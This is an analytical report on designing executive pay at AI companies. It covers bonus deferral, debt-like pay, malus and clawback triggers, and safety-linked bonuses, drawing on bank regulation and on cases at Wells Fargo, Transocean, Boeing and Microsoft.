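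Banks whose chief executives stood to gain more from a rising share price did worse in the 2008 financial crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured this incentive by how many dollars an executive would gain if the shares rose by 1%, and found that an increase of one standard deviation was associated with returns 9.6 percentage points lower. The link was weaker when they used the percentage of the bank that the executive owned. They attribute the losses to executives taking risks that they sincerely but wrongly thought would benefit shareholders.

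A third study looked at trading by chief executives at the 14 largest US financial institutions from 2000 to 2008. Bhagat and Bolton found that they were 30 times more likely to sell their bank's shares than to buy them, according to *Another CEO scandal?* in Maclean's. The ratio is less damning than it sounds, because people who receive shares as pay every year will naturally sell more often than they buy.

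The main findings are compatible, because an executive can take out a fortune over eight years and still have another at stake at the end. Deferring pay could have stopped the executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman from keeping bonuses for profits that vanished. But it would have done little about executives who had already bet a large part of their wealth on being right, and the founder of an AI company is more likely to be in that position.

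### What bank regulators require

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in many countries told banks to defer bonuses for staff who can materially affect the bank's risks. The EU's Capital Requirements Directive sets minimum terms for these deferrals. The UK relaxed its own minimum terms in October 2025, as the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, details in *PS21/25* (2025).

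| | EU | UK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of the bonus deferred | At least 40%, or 60% if the bonus is particularly large | At least 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of anything above it |
| Minimum period | Four years, or five for top managers at significant banks | Four years |
| Form of payment | At least half in shares or similar instruments | At least half in shares or similar instruments |

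The most senior UK bankers used to wait up to eight years for a full bonus, including a period when they had to keep shares they had received. They got none of the deferred part until the third year, but banks can now start paying it after one year. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) presents the change as a way to cut red tape and make the UK more competitive without bringing back reckless pay.

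The PRA based the four-year minimum partly on its analysis of how long bad decisions take to emerge, which found that banks discovered 70% of bad outcomes within four years but less than half within three. This is a sensible way to choose a period, but paying in instalments undoes some of the benefit. Under the new rules, a bank must defer £1,068,000 of a £2 million bonus, and it can pay that out in four annual instalments of £267,000. After three years, when more than half of the bad outcomes are still undiscovered, only the last £267,000 is unpaid, about 13% of the bonus. The PRA replies that banks should freeze payments during an investigation and can reduce a person's other unpaid awards.

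The United States has been trying to write a rule of this kind since 2010. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act required six federal agencies to jointly prohibit, within nine months, pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial institutions, as BankRegBlog explains in *The Third Attempt at Section 956*. The agencies proposed a rule in April 2011 and received more than 10,000 comments, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2024). In 2016 they proposed a different version, which would have made senior executives at the largest institutions wait four years for at least 60% of their annual bonuses.

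Four of the agencies proposed the 2016 text again in 2024, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve did not join them. All six had to agree, so the proposal never appeared in the official register, according to a memo by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) (2025). In March 2025 the FDIC withdrew its staff's authority to publish it. *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025), a post on The Advisors' Blog, reports that the rule moved from the short-term to the long-term part of the regulatory agenda later that year. There is no sign that the agencies have revived the proposal since, so the US still appears to have no rule more than 15 years after the deadline.

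### How a forced delay can backfire

*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show that making executives wait longer for their pay doesn't always make them more careful. In the model, a bank manager decides once how much effort to put into managing risk. Nobody else can see the choice, but less effort makes the bank more likely to fail in every later year. The shareholders can offer a bonus that the manager receives only if the bank has not failed by a chosen date.

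A later payment date gives shareholders better information. Suppose a carefully run bank has a 2% chance of failing each year and a carelessly run one 10%. After one year, 98% of the careful banks and 90% of the careless ones have survived, so survival is weak evidence of a careful manager. After five years the figures are 90% and 59%, so a careless manager is much more likely to have lost the bonus.

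Waiting also has a cost, because managers usually want their money sooner than shareholders need to part with it. If the manager discounts future pay by an extra 10 percentage points a year, a bonus worth $1 million to the manager today costs the shareholders about $1.1 million when they pay it after one year. When they pay it after five, it costs them about $1.65 million. Shareholders choose the date at which a little more information is no longer worth the extra cost. In the simplest version of the model, the yearly risk of failure is constant and the manager's pay is already better than any outside offer. The best waiting time in years is then

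T = 1/Δr

where Δr is the manager's extra discount rate. A rate of 10% gives ten years, and a rate of 25% gives four.

If a regulator imposes a longer wait, shareholders still design the rest of the contract, so they can change the size of the bonus or shift some of it into salary. The rule works like a tax on shareholders, and its effect depends on whether it adds more to the cost of a careful manager or a careless one.

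A moderate minimum delay leads to more care when managers have good offers elsewhere. Those offers fix the total value of the package, so shareholders who want more care have to lengthen the wait for pay instead of raising the bonus. Without a minimum, a contract that produces a lot of care might pay out after five years, and one that produces less care after three. A four-year minimum makes only the second contract more expensive, so shareholders move towards the first.

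A very long delay has the opposite effect. A ten-year minimum makes both contracts more expensive, but it adds more to the cost of the careful manager's contract, which needs a larger bonus, so shareholders settle for less care. If managers don't have good offers elsewhere, even a short delay can raise or lower risk, depending on how quickly evidence about their work arrives.

There is some evidence that banks rearrange pay in this way. The Bank of England hoped that its shorter deferral periods would help reverse a trend towards fixed pay, which banks can't easily reduce after a failure. The UK's cap on bonuses, abolished in 2023, had also encouraged that trend.

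Hoffmann and colleagues see bankers' contracts as a symptom of shareholders wanting too much risk because they expect the government to cover some of the losses. Making shareholders put up more of their own money would address this directly. AI companies have a similar problem, since their shareholders would not pay for all the harm a dangerous AI model could do to other people. A moderate delay in pay should help when executives have excellent offers elsewhere, as leading AI executives do. But the paper's economic model assumes that shareholders use pay to steer a manager who needs it. A founder with $15 billion in shares is both the manager and a major shareholder, and hardly needs the pay.

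### Pay that behaves like debt

Companies can also promise executives a fixed sum many years later, such as an uninsured pension. Economists call this debt-like pay because the executive is in a similar position to a lender. A $5 million pension is still worth $5 million if the share price triples, but may be worth almost nothing if the company goes bankrupt. An executive with a large pension has less to gain from a gamble than one who owns shares. Hoffmann and colleagues mention two related proposals. Edmans and Liu would combine shares with uninsured pensions, and Bolton and colleagues would tie a bank chief executive's pay to the market price of insurance against the bank's default.

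The evidence from ordinary companies is fairly encouraging. In 2007, US companies had to start disclosing much more about the pensions and deferred pay they owed their executives. Wei and Yermack (2011) found that when these disclosures showed a chief executive held a lot of this debt-like pay, the company's bond prices rose and its share price fell, apparently because investors expected the executive to take fewer risks. Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2015) found that US banks whose chief executives held more debt-like pay relative to shares in 2006 had a lower risk of default and did better in the financial crisis. However, the pay may not have caused the caution, because cautious companies may also be more likely to offer pensions.

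Debt-like pay gives executives a reason to avoid bankruptcy, but an AI model can do great harm without bankrupting its developer. Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand, could face an enormous damages claim and still pay its executives' pensions. If the company had borrowed heavily or signed large computing contracts expecting its revenue to keep growing, a long delay might threaten those pensions more than a release would. Debt-like pay is useful here because a successful launch doesn't increase it, which is also true of deferred cash.

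### A scheme for an AI company

The deferral period should depend on how long harm takes to appear, but nobody has figures for AI like the PRA's for banks. Some failures appear almost at once, as when users get around a safeguard in the first week. Others could take years to appear, as when somebody slowly builds a weapon with a model's help. Boeing is a useful comparison because its mistakes also involved a complicated technical product. Its test pilot had the alarming simulator session in 2012, and the two crashes came in October 2018 and March 2019. If Boeing had deferred its 2012 bonuses for four years, it would have finished paying them well before the first crash.

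A seven-year deferral would have covered both crashes and is a reasonable starting point. An AI company should also record when each safety failure began and when somebody discovered it, and adjust the period for later awards as the evidence grows. It should pay the deferred part all at once at the end, because annual instalments would pay out most of the money before the slower harms appeared.

Hoffmann and colleagues' warning about long delays applies less to a chief executive's pay at a very large AI company. At the extra discount rate of 10 percentage points, deferring a payment for seven years roughly doubles its cost to the company. If a chief executive values the deferred part at $10.8 million today, the company pays about $22 million in today's money. That cost is too small to change how much care the shareholders of a $1.5 trillion company want. The cost could matter if the company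 applied the same terms to thousands of engineers, many of whom need the money sooner. The longest deferral should therefore be for people who make or shape threshold decisions.

The next choice is how to hold the money. The table shows what happens to $10.8 million of deferred pay, ignoring interest. In the first column, the company puts cash into a separate account that its creditors can't claim. In the last column, it makes an unsecured promise to pay.

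| Event before payment | Cash in a separate account | Shares | Debt-like promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A launch doubles the share price | $10.8 million | $21.6 million | $10.8 million |
| A delay halves the share price | $10.8 million | $5.4 million | $10.8 million |
| The company goes bankrupt | $10.8 million | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |

Bank regulators want at least half of a bonus in shares or similar instruments so that its value falls when the bank does badly. An AI company should defer cash instead, because shares would reward the executive for a launch and penalise a delay. Cash in a separate account also keeps its value if caution hurts the company's finances. But the special committee must be able to decide that the executive loses the cash, since otherwise the executive would receive it regardless of their conduct.

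The company shouldn't pay early if an executive leaves or somebody buys the business. Executives also shouldn't forfeit the money simply by resigning, because that would discourage a chief executive who had lost confidence in the company's safety work from leaving. The contract should also forbid borrowing against the deferred award or insuring it. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no such hedges in bank chief executives' reported trades in their own shares, but a ban would do no harm.

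### Shares the founder already owns

Deferral doesn't cover shares that have already vested, so it leaves a very large gap at a company that its founder still runs, though only a minor one where the chief executive arrived recently.

Suppose the hypothetical chief executive earns $18 million a year, about what Amodei received for 2025. Deferring 60% of it would put $10.8 million at risk. The amount deferred under bank rules would be smaller, because they exclude salary. Without salary and security costs, about $14.6 million of Amodei's package remains, and 60% of that is $8.8 million.

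The chief executive's shares are worth $15 billion, so the $10.8 million in deferred pay is about 0.07% of the stake. If a delay cut the share price by 5%, the executive would lose $750 million, or 69 times the deferred pay. A release that raised the price by just 0.1% would bring the executive $15 million, more than offsetting the loss of the whole deferred award. Even if seven years of awards built up unpaid, the company would be holding only $75.6 million.

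The company could defer a larger sum by paying the chief executive more, but to put $750 million at risk from a single year's award, it would have to raise pay to $1.25 billion. Few shareholders would agree to that, and it would work against the aim of reducing the chief executive's financial interest in the company.

The founder's stake is also far larger relative to pay than those of the bankers for whom regulators designed these rules. In Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample, the median chief executive's shares and options were worth a little over eight times annual pay, compared with more than 800 times for the hypothetical founder's stake.

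Deferral can matter much more for hired executives than for founders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*, reports that Clayton Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, earned $627.5 million in 2025. Deferring 60% of that would put $376.5 million at risk. Courtney Yu of the pay data firm Equilar told Reuters that founders rarely need large annual pay because they can live off the shares they already own. An AI company should still defer pay for its senior researchers and hired managers, who may have most of their wealth in unvested awards, but it shouldn't expect the same rule to change a founder's decisions.

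### Would holding shares for longer help?

A company can restrict the sale of shares an executive already owns if the executive agrees. Anthropic's founders, for example, have agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing. A board could ask for a much longer restriction so that executives can't sell before bad news emerges.

Bear Stearns and Lehman both had rules of this kind. Their executives generally had to wait five years before selling shares they received as pay, although Lehman also granted options that executives could often exercise within a year. The wait would have restrained a new executive, but most of the top executives had been there long enough that another batch of old shares became free to sell each year. Bebchuk and colleagues found that executives at both banks sold more shares between 2000 and 2007 than they still held in 2008. Lloyd Blankfein,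 then chief executive of Goldman Sachs, suggested in 2009 that senior executives should keep most of their shares at least until they retire, which would restrain long-serving executives too.

A longer holding period removes a chief executive's incentive to rush a release to avoid a temporary fall in the share price. Suppose the chief executive plans to sell $3 billion of shares next month, and delaying a release would cut the price by 5% for half a year. The delay would cost the executive $150 million. If the executive couldn't sell for five years, the delay would cost nothing, because the price would have recovered before the sale.

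But delaying a release could also cause a lasting fall in the share price, which may be the bigger worry in a race between AI companies. An executive who was free to sell might have sold half the stake over those five years. If a delay then let a rival take customers permanently and cut the share price by 5%, that executive would lose $375 million on the remaining $7.5 billion. An executive required to keep the whole stake would lose $750 million, so the holding rule would have doubled the financial reason to release the model.

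With a long holding period, an executive would lose more in a disaster, as supporters point out, but would also lose proportionally more from a delay, so the two effects cancel out. The finding that banks did worse when their chief executives had more at stake also casts doubt on the idea that owning more shares makes an executive act more safely, though it doesn't prove that large stakes caused the losses.

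It would be better for founders to sell shares on a fixed timetable and lock up the proceeds. If the hypothetical founder sold $3 billion of shares, a little under $2 billion might remain after Californian and federal tax, which the founder could put into a separate account for seven years on the same terms as deferred pay. A 5% fall in the share price would then cost the founder $600 million instead of $750 million, and the special committee could cancel a sum about 175 times as large as the deferred part of a year's pay. The account could hold government bonds, so its value wouldn't depend on the next launch.

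No leading AI company is known to have such an arrangement, and a founder would have to agree to it. Anthropic's founders could agree without giving up control, because they can sell nearly all their shares and keep their say in the founders' special vote. A board has the most leverage when a founder wants something from the company. For example, if a founder asks to sell shares before the restrictions from a stock market listing expire, the company could agree on condition that the proceeds go into the locked account.

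## Reducing and recovering pay after misconduct

Deferring pay lets a company cancel it later, but somebody still has to decide to do so. In the earlier hypothetical case of an executive who hid bad test results, the company had deferred $6 million until 2032 and already paid $4 million. Cancelling the $6 million through malus is much easier than recovering the $4 million through clawback.

### From complaint to collection

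Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, gives guidance on the procedure in *Remuneration* (2025). A bank should decide in advance which kinds of case can lead to a loss of pay, and who reports and decides them. Once an investigation starts, the bank freezes all the person's unpaid awards. Its risk, audit and legal staff supply evidence, and the accused person can respond. The bank then sets the amount, taking into account fines, losses, harm to customers and the person's closeness to the failure. It gives its reasons in writing, and can take more later if the damage turns out to be worse.

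An AI company should give this job to the special committee and its own lawyers, because staff who report to the chief executive can't credibly investigate the chief executive. In the example, the committee would freeze the $6 million as soon as a complaint looked credible. If the complaint proved unfounded, the executive would still receive the money in 2032.

Deciding how much pay to cancel or recover is harder at an AI company than at a bank. A bank can start from a fine or a trading loss, but hiding a test result may cause no measurable harm. The company should therefore fix the proportions in the contract, for example all unpaid awards for deliberate concealment and a quarter of them for carelessness.

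A company can cancel unpaid money by refusing to pay it, leaving an executive who objects to sue. To claw back money it has already paid, the company has to sue, and by then the executive may have spent it. An executive in California keeps a little under $2 million of a $4 million bonus after tax, so repaying the full amount requires a little over $2 million from other funds, which the executive can then try to recover from the tax authorities. California also limits employers' ability to take back wages they have already paid, which gives the executive another argument in court. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's rulebook, UK banks may award variable pay only if they could recover it, but even a valid claim recovers little from someone who no longer has the money.

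Companies can still claw back pay from a rich person when the evidence is strong. McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Stephen Easterbrook, in 2019 over a relationship with an employee, but let him keep his severance pay. It sued him in 2020, alleging that he had hidden other relationships from its investigators. In December 2021, after 16 months of litigation, he returned cash and shares worth more than $105 million.

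### Misstated accounts and misconduct

The SEC's Rule 10D-1 directs US stock exchanges to require listed companies to recover some executive pay after correcting their accounts. The rule affects more than 5,300 companies, according to BakerHostetler's *SEC Adopts Final Rule Requiring Recovery of Incentive-Based Compensation Awarded in Error*. Suppose an executive's bonus is 1% of profit. The company reports a profit of $1 billion and pays $10 million, then corrects the profit to $700 million. It must recover $3 million, even if the executive had nothing to do with the error. Cooley's *SEC adopts clawback rules* (2022) quotes the SEC's reasoning that the executive was never entitled to the extra money.

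UK bank rules cover a much wider range of failures but leave more to the bank's judgement.

| | US listing rule | UK bank rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The company has to correct its accounts | Misbehaviour, serious error or a serious failure of risk management, even without losses |
| People covered | Current and former executive officers | Staff who can materially affect the bank's risks, including senior people who should have known |
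| Period for recovery | Pay received in the three financial years before the correction became necessary | Usually seven years from the award, or up to ten for senior managers under investigation |
| Amount | The excess over what the correct figures would have earned | The bank decides, up to the whole variable award |

According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the US rule applies to companies with a controlling shareholder, and an exchange can delist a company that doesn't comply. Anthropic must therefore have a recovery policy despite its founders' voting control. But the rule covers only pay that depends on financial results or the share price and that the executive received after the listing. It doesn't cover salary or shares that vest simply because the executive stays, and it probably doesn't cover the awards that Anthropic tied to its stock market listing. If a chief executive hid a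 dangerous test result and the accounts were correct, the rule would not require the company to recover anything.

An older law, section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, can require a founder to repay profits from selling their own shares. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and the finance chief must repay any bonuses and any profits from selling the company's shares in the year after it published the false figures. A founder who had sold $3 billion of shares could owe a very large sum. But only the SEC can enforce this law, which also applies only when a company has misstated its accounts.

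The SEC may soon let companies disclose less about executive pay. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposal Would Significantly Reduce Executive Pay Disclosure* (2026) describes a plan published in May. Newly listed companies of any size would have lighter disclosure duties for at least five years and would not have to hold advisory shareholder votes on pay. These rules would apply to Anthropic if it went public. In November the SEC also proposed focusing pay disclosure on the chief executive and the finance chief. Neither proposal is final, and the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not list Rule 10D-1 among the rules it would amend.

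### Wells Fargo's recoveries

Two Wells Fargo executives eventually lost a great deal of pay over accounts that customers had not requested. In their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), the bank's independent directors describe a fairly steady rise in allegations from 2007 until late 2013, when a newspaper exposed the practice in Los Angeles. Managers first described it to the board as a noteworthy risk in February 2014.

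Carrie Tolstedt ran the retail bank and reported to the chief executive, John Stumpf. In May 2015 the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank. The board's risk committee had asked how many people the retail bank had dismissed over the practice, but that month's presentation mentioned 230 dismissals and omitted the far higher total. The directors concluded that Tolstedt and her risk officer had kept dismissal figures from the board. Late that year, senior directors pressed Stumpf to remove her, but he declined, calling her "the best banker in America", according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*.

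On 8 September 2016 Wells Fargo settled with the city and two federal regulators. KQED's *Wells Fargo Claws Back $75 Million More From 2 Executives* puts the penalty at $185 million. The board learned only then that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees since 2011. Seventeen days later, the board began taking money from the two executives.

| Date | Executive | What the board took | Amount |
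| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 September 2016 | Stumpf | Unvested share awards | $41 million |
| 25 September 2016 | Tolstedt | Unvested share awards | $19 million |
| 7 April 2017 | Tolstedt | Options she had not yet used | $47 million |
| 7 April 2017 | Stumpf | Pay he had received in March 2016 | $28 million |

Wells Fargo (2017) said these actions and the pay cuts for other senior leaders totaled more than $180 million and were among the largest in corporate history. Only Stumpf's $28 million, about a fifth of the amount taken from him and Tolstedt, had already been paid out. The board could cancel the rest because the bank still controlled it. Tolstedt lost her options because the directors decided, after she had left, that there had been cause to dismiss her.

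Stumpf received the $28 million more than two years after the newspaper article and ten months after the city sued. If the board had frozen the award in May 2015, it would not have needed to recover it. Even after the first cancellation, he left with shares and retirement pay that press reports put at roughly $130 million.

The investigation took more than six months and included 100 interviews and a search of 35 million documents. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, on her lawyers' advice. An AI company could require executives to cooperate with an inquiry to receive their deferred pay. Public authorities took much longer than the board. Stumpf paid a $17.5 million penalty in 2020, and in 2023 Tolstedt agreed to pay $17 million and pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination.

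### Do clawback terms change behaviour?

Wells Fargo had clawback policies while Tolstedt was keeping figures from its board, so the threat of losing pay doesn't always prevent concealment. But a broader study by Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu in 2012 found that US companies that adopted clawback terms voluntarily, before the SEC required them, corrected their accounts less often afterwards and paid their auditors lower fees. These companies may have been improving their controls in other ways at the same time.

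In 2015 the same researchers found that managers had come to rely less on accounting judgements to raise reported profits, and more on business decisions such as cutting research spending. Total manipulation did not fall. The companies' profits and share prices improved at first, but the gains reversed after about three years. An AI executive who would lose pay for hiding a failed test could respond similarly by ordering fewer tests.

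Companies that correct their accounts less often may also be admitting fewer mistakes. In an experiment published in 2015, Jonathan Pyzoha asked financial executives whether they would agree to an auditor's proposed correction. Under a clawback rule, those with more incentive pay at stake were less willing to agree, unless the auditor was of high quality. The SEC's economists also worried that managers would label serious errors as minor to avoid repaying anything. The final rule covers both kinds of error, which the economists thought would probably reduce the temptation, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rules on Compensation Clawbacks*.

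In a 2018 laboratory experiment for the Bank of England, Harris, Mercieca, Soane and Tanaka found that malus made participants take less risk when their bonus rose with their returns. The effect weakened when participants had to reach a high target to earn a bonus, which is closer to the position of executives trying to beat a rival to a launch. Shareholders can also offset the threat of lost bonuses by paying executives a higher salary, which clawback terms seldom cover.

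None of these studies covered decisions about dangerous products. They suggest that clawback terms affect what executives do, but that executives may avoid the trigger rather than behave better. An AI company therefore needs to word its triggers carefully.

### Triggers for an AI company

An executive at an AI company could lose pay for doing any of the following:

- training, using or releasing a model without a written approval that the company's rules require, or letting staff do so;
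- knowingly withholding, delaying or altering a test result that the special committee was due to receive, or cancelling a planned test without telling it;
- approving a public statement about tests or safeguards that the executive knew, or would have known after reasonable checks, was false in an important respect.

A missing approval is the easiest trigger to prove, because it only requires checking whether a signed document existed on the release date. According to 2025 reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's board in 2022 that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents and found approval for only one. Executives could evade this trigger by calling a new model a minor update or a release a "preview", which is another reason for someone else to decide what needs approval.

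It is harder to prove that an executive withheld results, because the executive can say that a test seemed unreliable or that someone forgot to forward the results. At Wells Fargo, the figure of 230 dismissals was real, but the presentation misled directors by what it left out. An AI company can avoid many of these disputes by automatically sending results from the agreed test plan to the committee. An executive would then have to interfere with the system to hide a result, which would leave evidence. The trigger covers cancelled tests because executives could otherwise protect their pay by not looking for problems.

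Public statements are easy to find but often hard to prove false. Anthropic's public and private accounts of its research speed-up differed, but both can be true if the public one gave a best estimate and the private one described a possibility, so a careful committee might not recover any pay. A rule that recovers pay for false statements would work better for definite claims, such as that a safeguard had blocked 48 of 50 attacks when it had blocked 40. The rule may also encourage companies to publish vaguer statements, which is a good reason for regulators to specify which numbers companies must report.

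Barclays offers a precedent for the third trigger. Its former chief executive, Jes Staley, approved a letter to a regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In 2023 the regulator found that the letter was misleading and that Staley had acted recklessly, and Barclays cancelled £17.8 million of his unpaid awards. A finding by an outside authority is especially useful against a founder, because the founder can't replace the people who made the finding.

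### Enforcing the terms against a founder

The committee has to enforce the other two triggers itself, and a founder with voting control may be able to remove its members. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes and has long taken a salary of $1, so even if the board used clawback, it would have almost no pay to recover. At Anthropic, a committee of directors chosen by the trust could cancel a founder's award without being voted out by the founders. To recover money already paid, the committee would also need its own authority and budget to sue, since the company's lawyers normally answer to management.

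Holding pay back would be better than relying on a lawsuit to recover it. An outside trustee could hold the deferred pay and release it only after the committee certified that no trigger had occurred, with an arbitrator to settle disputes. The founder would then have to make a case for receiving the money, and could not avoid this by replacing the company's lawyers. The contract should also bar the founder from voting to remove committee members during an inquiry. These measures don't cover shares the founder already owns, unless the founder has agreed to place the proceeds of a sale with the trustee.

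All three triggers could discourage people from admitting mistakes. Suppose an executive discovers in 2029 that a 2027 release went ahead without a required signature. Reporting it could cost the executive $10 million, while staying silent might cost nothing. The contract should let executives keep their pay if they made an honest mistake and report it within, say, two weeks of discovering it. Anyone who deliberately broke a rule should still lose money, but less if they come forward before an inquiry begins.

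The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to consider cutting the pay of senior control staff responsible for weaknesses in their own function. If an AI company copied this too broadly, the evaluators who run its tests would have a reason to keep quiet about a danger they had missed. Wells Fargo's board treated senior leaders differently if they had made good-faith efforts to challenge the sales targets or report concerns. An AI company should write that protection into its contracts, so that evaluators who find an old mistake know beforehand that reporting it is safe.

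## Tying pay to safety results

Malus and clawback punish executives who break rules, but they don't reward anyone for making a model safer. A company can try to reward safety by making part of each year's bonus depend on it. Oil, aircraft and software companies have tried this and published enough figures to show what executives gained or lost.

### Results, process or a condition

Suppose an AI company's chief executive has a target bonus of $10 million, with $8 million tied to revenue and $2 million to safety. The company could pay the $2 million for results, such as a year without a serious incident. But serious incidents are rare. If careless management causes one every ten years on average, a careless executive will still collect the $2 million in most years.

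The company could instead pay for process, such as finishing every planned test before a release and fixing known weaknesses on time. Directors can check this every year, and the executive has more control over it. But staff can finish every test without making the model safer.

In both cases, high revenue can make up for poor safety. If revenue is far above plan and the revenue part of the bonus pays 150% of its target, the executive receives $12 million even if the safety part pays nothing. The company can prevent this by cancelling the whole bonus after a safety failure. An executive could then lose $12 million by admitting a failure, and directors who find the penalty too harsh may decide that no failure occurred. The rule therefore works best when it depends on something easy to check, such as whether a required test took place.

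### Why a bonus can draw effort away from safety

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of employees who have several tasks. An employee divides limited time between the tasks, but the employer can measure only some of them, and a bonus can reward only those. If the bonus is larger, the employee works longer but also neglects the unmeasured work, so the employer has to weigh the neglected work against the bonus's benefits.

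For example, a manager runs routine tests, which the company can count, and also searches for dangers that nobody has thought of, which it can't measure. An hour of testing is worth $100 to the company and an hour of searching is worth $150. Each extra hour of testing takes 0.6 hours away from searching. If the company can measure testing precisely, the best bonus for an extra hour of it is

b = v − s × u

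where v is the value of an hour of testing, u is the value of an hour of searching, and s is the searching time lost. That gives 100 − 0.6 × 150, or $10. A company that ignored the lost searching would offer $100. If each extra hour of testing displaced a full hour of searching, the result would be −$50, and the company should pay no bonus for testing at all.

Revenue is easy to measure, but much of what makes an AI model safe is not. Adding a safety bonus to a revenue bonus helps only with the parts of safety that the company can measure, and may draw attention away from the rest. This reasoning instead supports reducing the revenue bonus, or giving the work that is hard to measure to someone on a fixed salary, such as a safety officer paid in cash.

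### Transocean's bonuses after Deepwater Horizon

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. Eleven people died, nine of them Transocean employees, and oil poured from the well for months. According to Transocean's *Form 10-K/A* (2011), safety determined 25% of its executives' 2010 bonuses. Half of that share depended on the rate of recorded injuries and half on a score for how severe each incident could have been. The table gives payouts as a percentage of their targets.

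| Year | Injuries per 200,000 hours worked | Severity score | Deaths | Safety part | Whole bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | 0.86 | 43.5 | 2 | 0% | 87.4% |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 | 67.4% | 44.8% |

Under the formula, the safety part for 2010 should have paid 115%, because the injury rate narrowly missed its target and the severity score was better than its target. The deaths made little difference to either measure. A fatal incident added 30 points to the fleet-wide severity total of 7,133. Even if each of the nine deaths counted separately, they would make up less than 4% of that total. A death counted the same in the injury rate as an injury that needed a few stitches, and neither measure included spilled oil. Each rig's managers also assigned the severity values for its incidents, although the company reviewed them.

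The directors paid nothing for the part of the bonus based on the injury rate because of the deaths, as the chief executive had suggested. This reduced his bonus, which had a target of $900,000 a year, by about $107,000. In 2009 the same committee had cancelled the whole bonus after four deaths in separate accidents, so executives received more for the year of the disaster than for the year before it. The directors used their discretion to correct the formula's result in both years, but not in proportion to the harm.

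Transocean told shareholders in 2011 that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". Dittrick reports in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* that, after widespread press coverage, the company's senior executives said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. Correspondence published by Transocean (2011) shows that the SEC's staff pressed the company to put deaths and past injury rates next to its explanation of the bonuses. With those figures side by side, investors could see that the injury rate had improved for two years while deaths rose.

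In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery's injury rate had been well below the industry average, and that this gave managers a false sense of security. The low injury rate didn't show that the risk of an explosion was low, because slips and cuts have different causes from explosions. Similarly, an AI company could reduce the number of rude or inaccurate answers its model gives without learning whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

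BP, which had hired the Deepwater Horizon, went further than Transocean by announcing that staff bonuses for the last three months of 2010 would depend only on safety. This removed the competing reward for output, in line with Holmström and Milgrom's model, but only for those three months.

### Boeing's changing weights

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that Boeing would base 60% of annual bonuses in its commercial aircraft business on safety and quality. Financial results had previously determined 75% of those bonuses.

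Boeing later dropped the 60% weight. For 2025, according to its *2026 Investor Update* (2026), the company adopted a single bonus score for its leaders and much of its workforce. Financial results made up 80% of the score. The other 20% covered safety and "execution", which means progress on business plans and commitments to customers.

| Part of the 2025 score | Weight | Points earned |
| --- | --- | --- |
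| Free cash flow | 40% | 76 |
| Core earnings per share | 20% | 0 |
| Revenue | 20% | 40 |
| Safety and execution | 20% | 15 |
| Total | 100% | 131 |

Executives could have scored zero on safety and execution and still received 116% of their target, before any adjustment for individual performance. Readers can't tell from the published total how many of the 15 points came from safety, because good safety results could offset delays in certifying aircraft.

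Boeing's choice of measures was better than the weight it gave them. It developed some of them with the FAA, and its measures include unfinished work on aircraft leaving the factory and hours spent redoing work. Before a panel blew out of a Boeing aircraft in 2024, workers had removed it to repair nearby rivets, and nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place. Measures of unfinished and repeated work might have given some warning of that accident, but they would not have detected the flawed software behind the two earlier crashes, which was a design mistake.

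Boeing has also attached a safety condition to share awards. The awards it granted in March 2024 depend on three years of cash flow, and its product safety record can reduce them but not increase them, according to *Share-Based Compensation and Other Compensation Arrangements*, a note in its accounts. In early 2025, most of the leadership team's long-term pay was in options that would be worthless unless the share price rose by more than 20%. Boeing returned to performance shares in 2026. A safety condition on one award has little effect if the next one rewards executives for a large rise in the share price.

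### Microsoft's security bonus

Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security in 2024, after a US government review blamed the company's poor security culture for a Chinese intrusion into American officials' email. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked for a smaller bonus for the year to June 2024, and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million.

Security counted for 10% of Nadella's bonus in fiscal 2025. Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), its annual report to shareholders on pay and governance, shows that the directors gave him 140% for security out of a possible 200%. His target bonus was $7.5 million, so that score earned him $1,050,000, or about 1% of his total pay of $96.5 million. A perfect score would have earned him another $450,000. He had given up more than three times the $1.5 million maximum for security when he asked for a smaller bonus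 in 2024.

The directors justified the 140% mostly by describing work done. They cited the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, a new programme with European governments and help for rural hospitals, but didn't say how many serious breaches occurred or how many known weaknesses remained. In July 2025, just after the scoring year ended, attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into organisations including US government agencies. A researcher had demonstrated a version of the attack at a hacking contest in May. The company may have prevented many other breaches, so this one doesn't prove that the score was too high, but outsiders can't check a score based on a description of effort.

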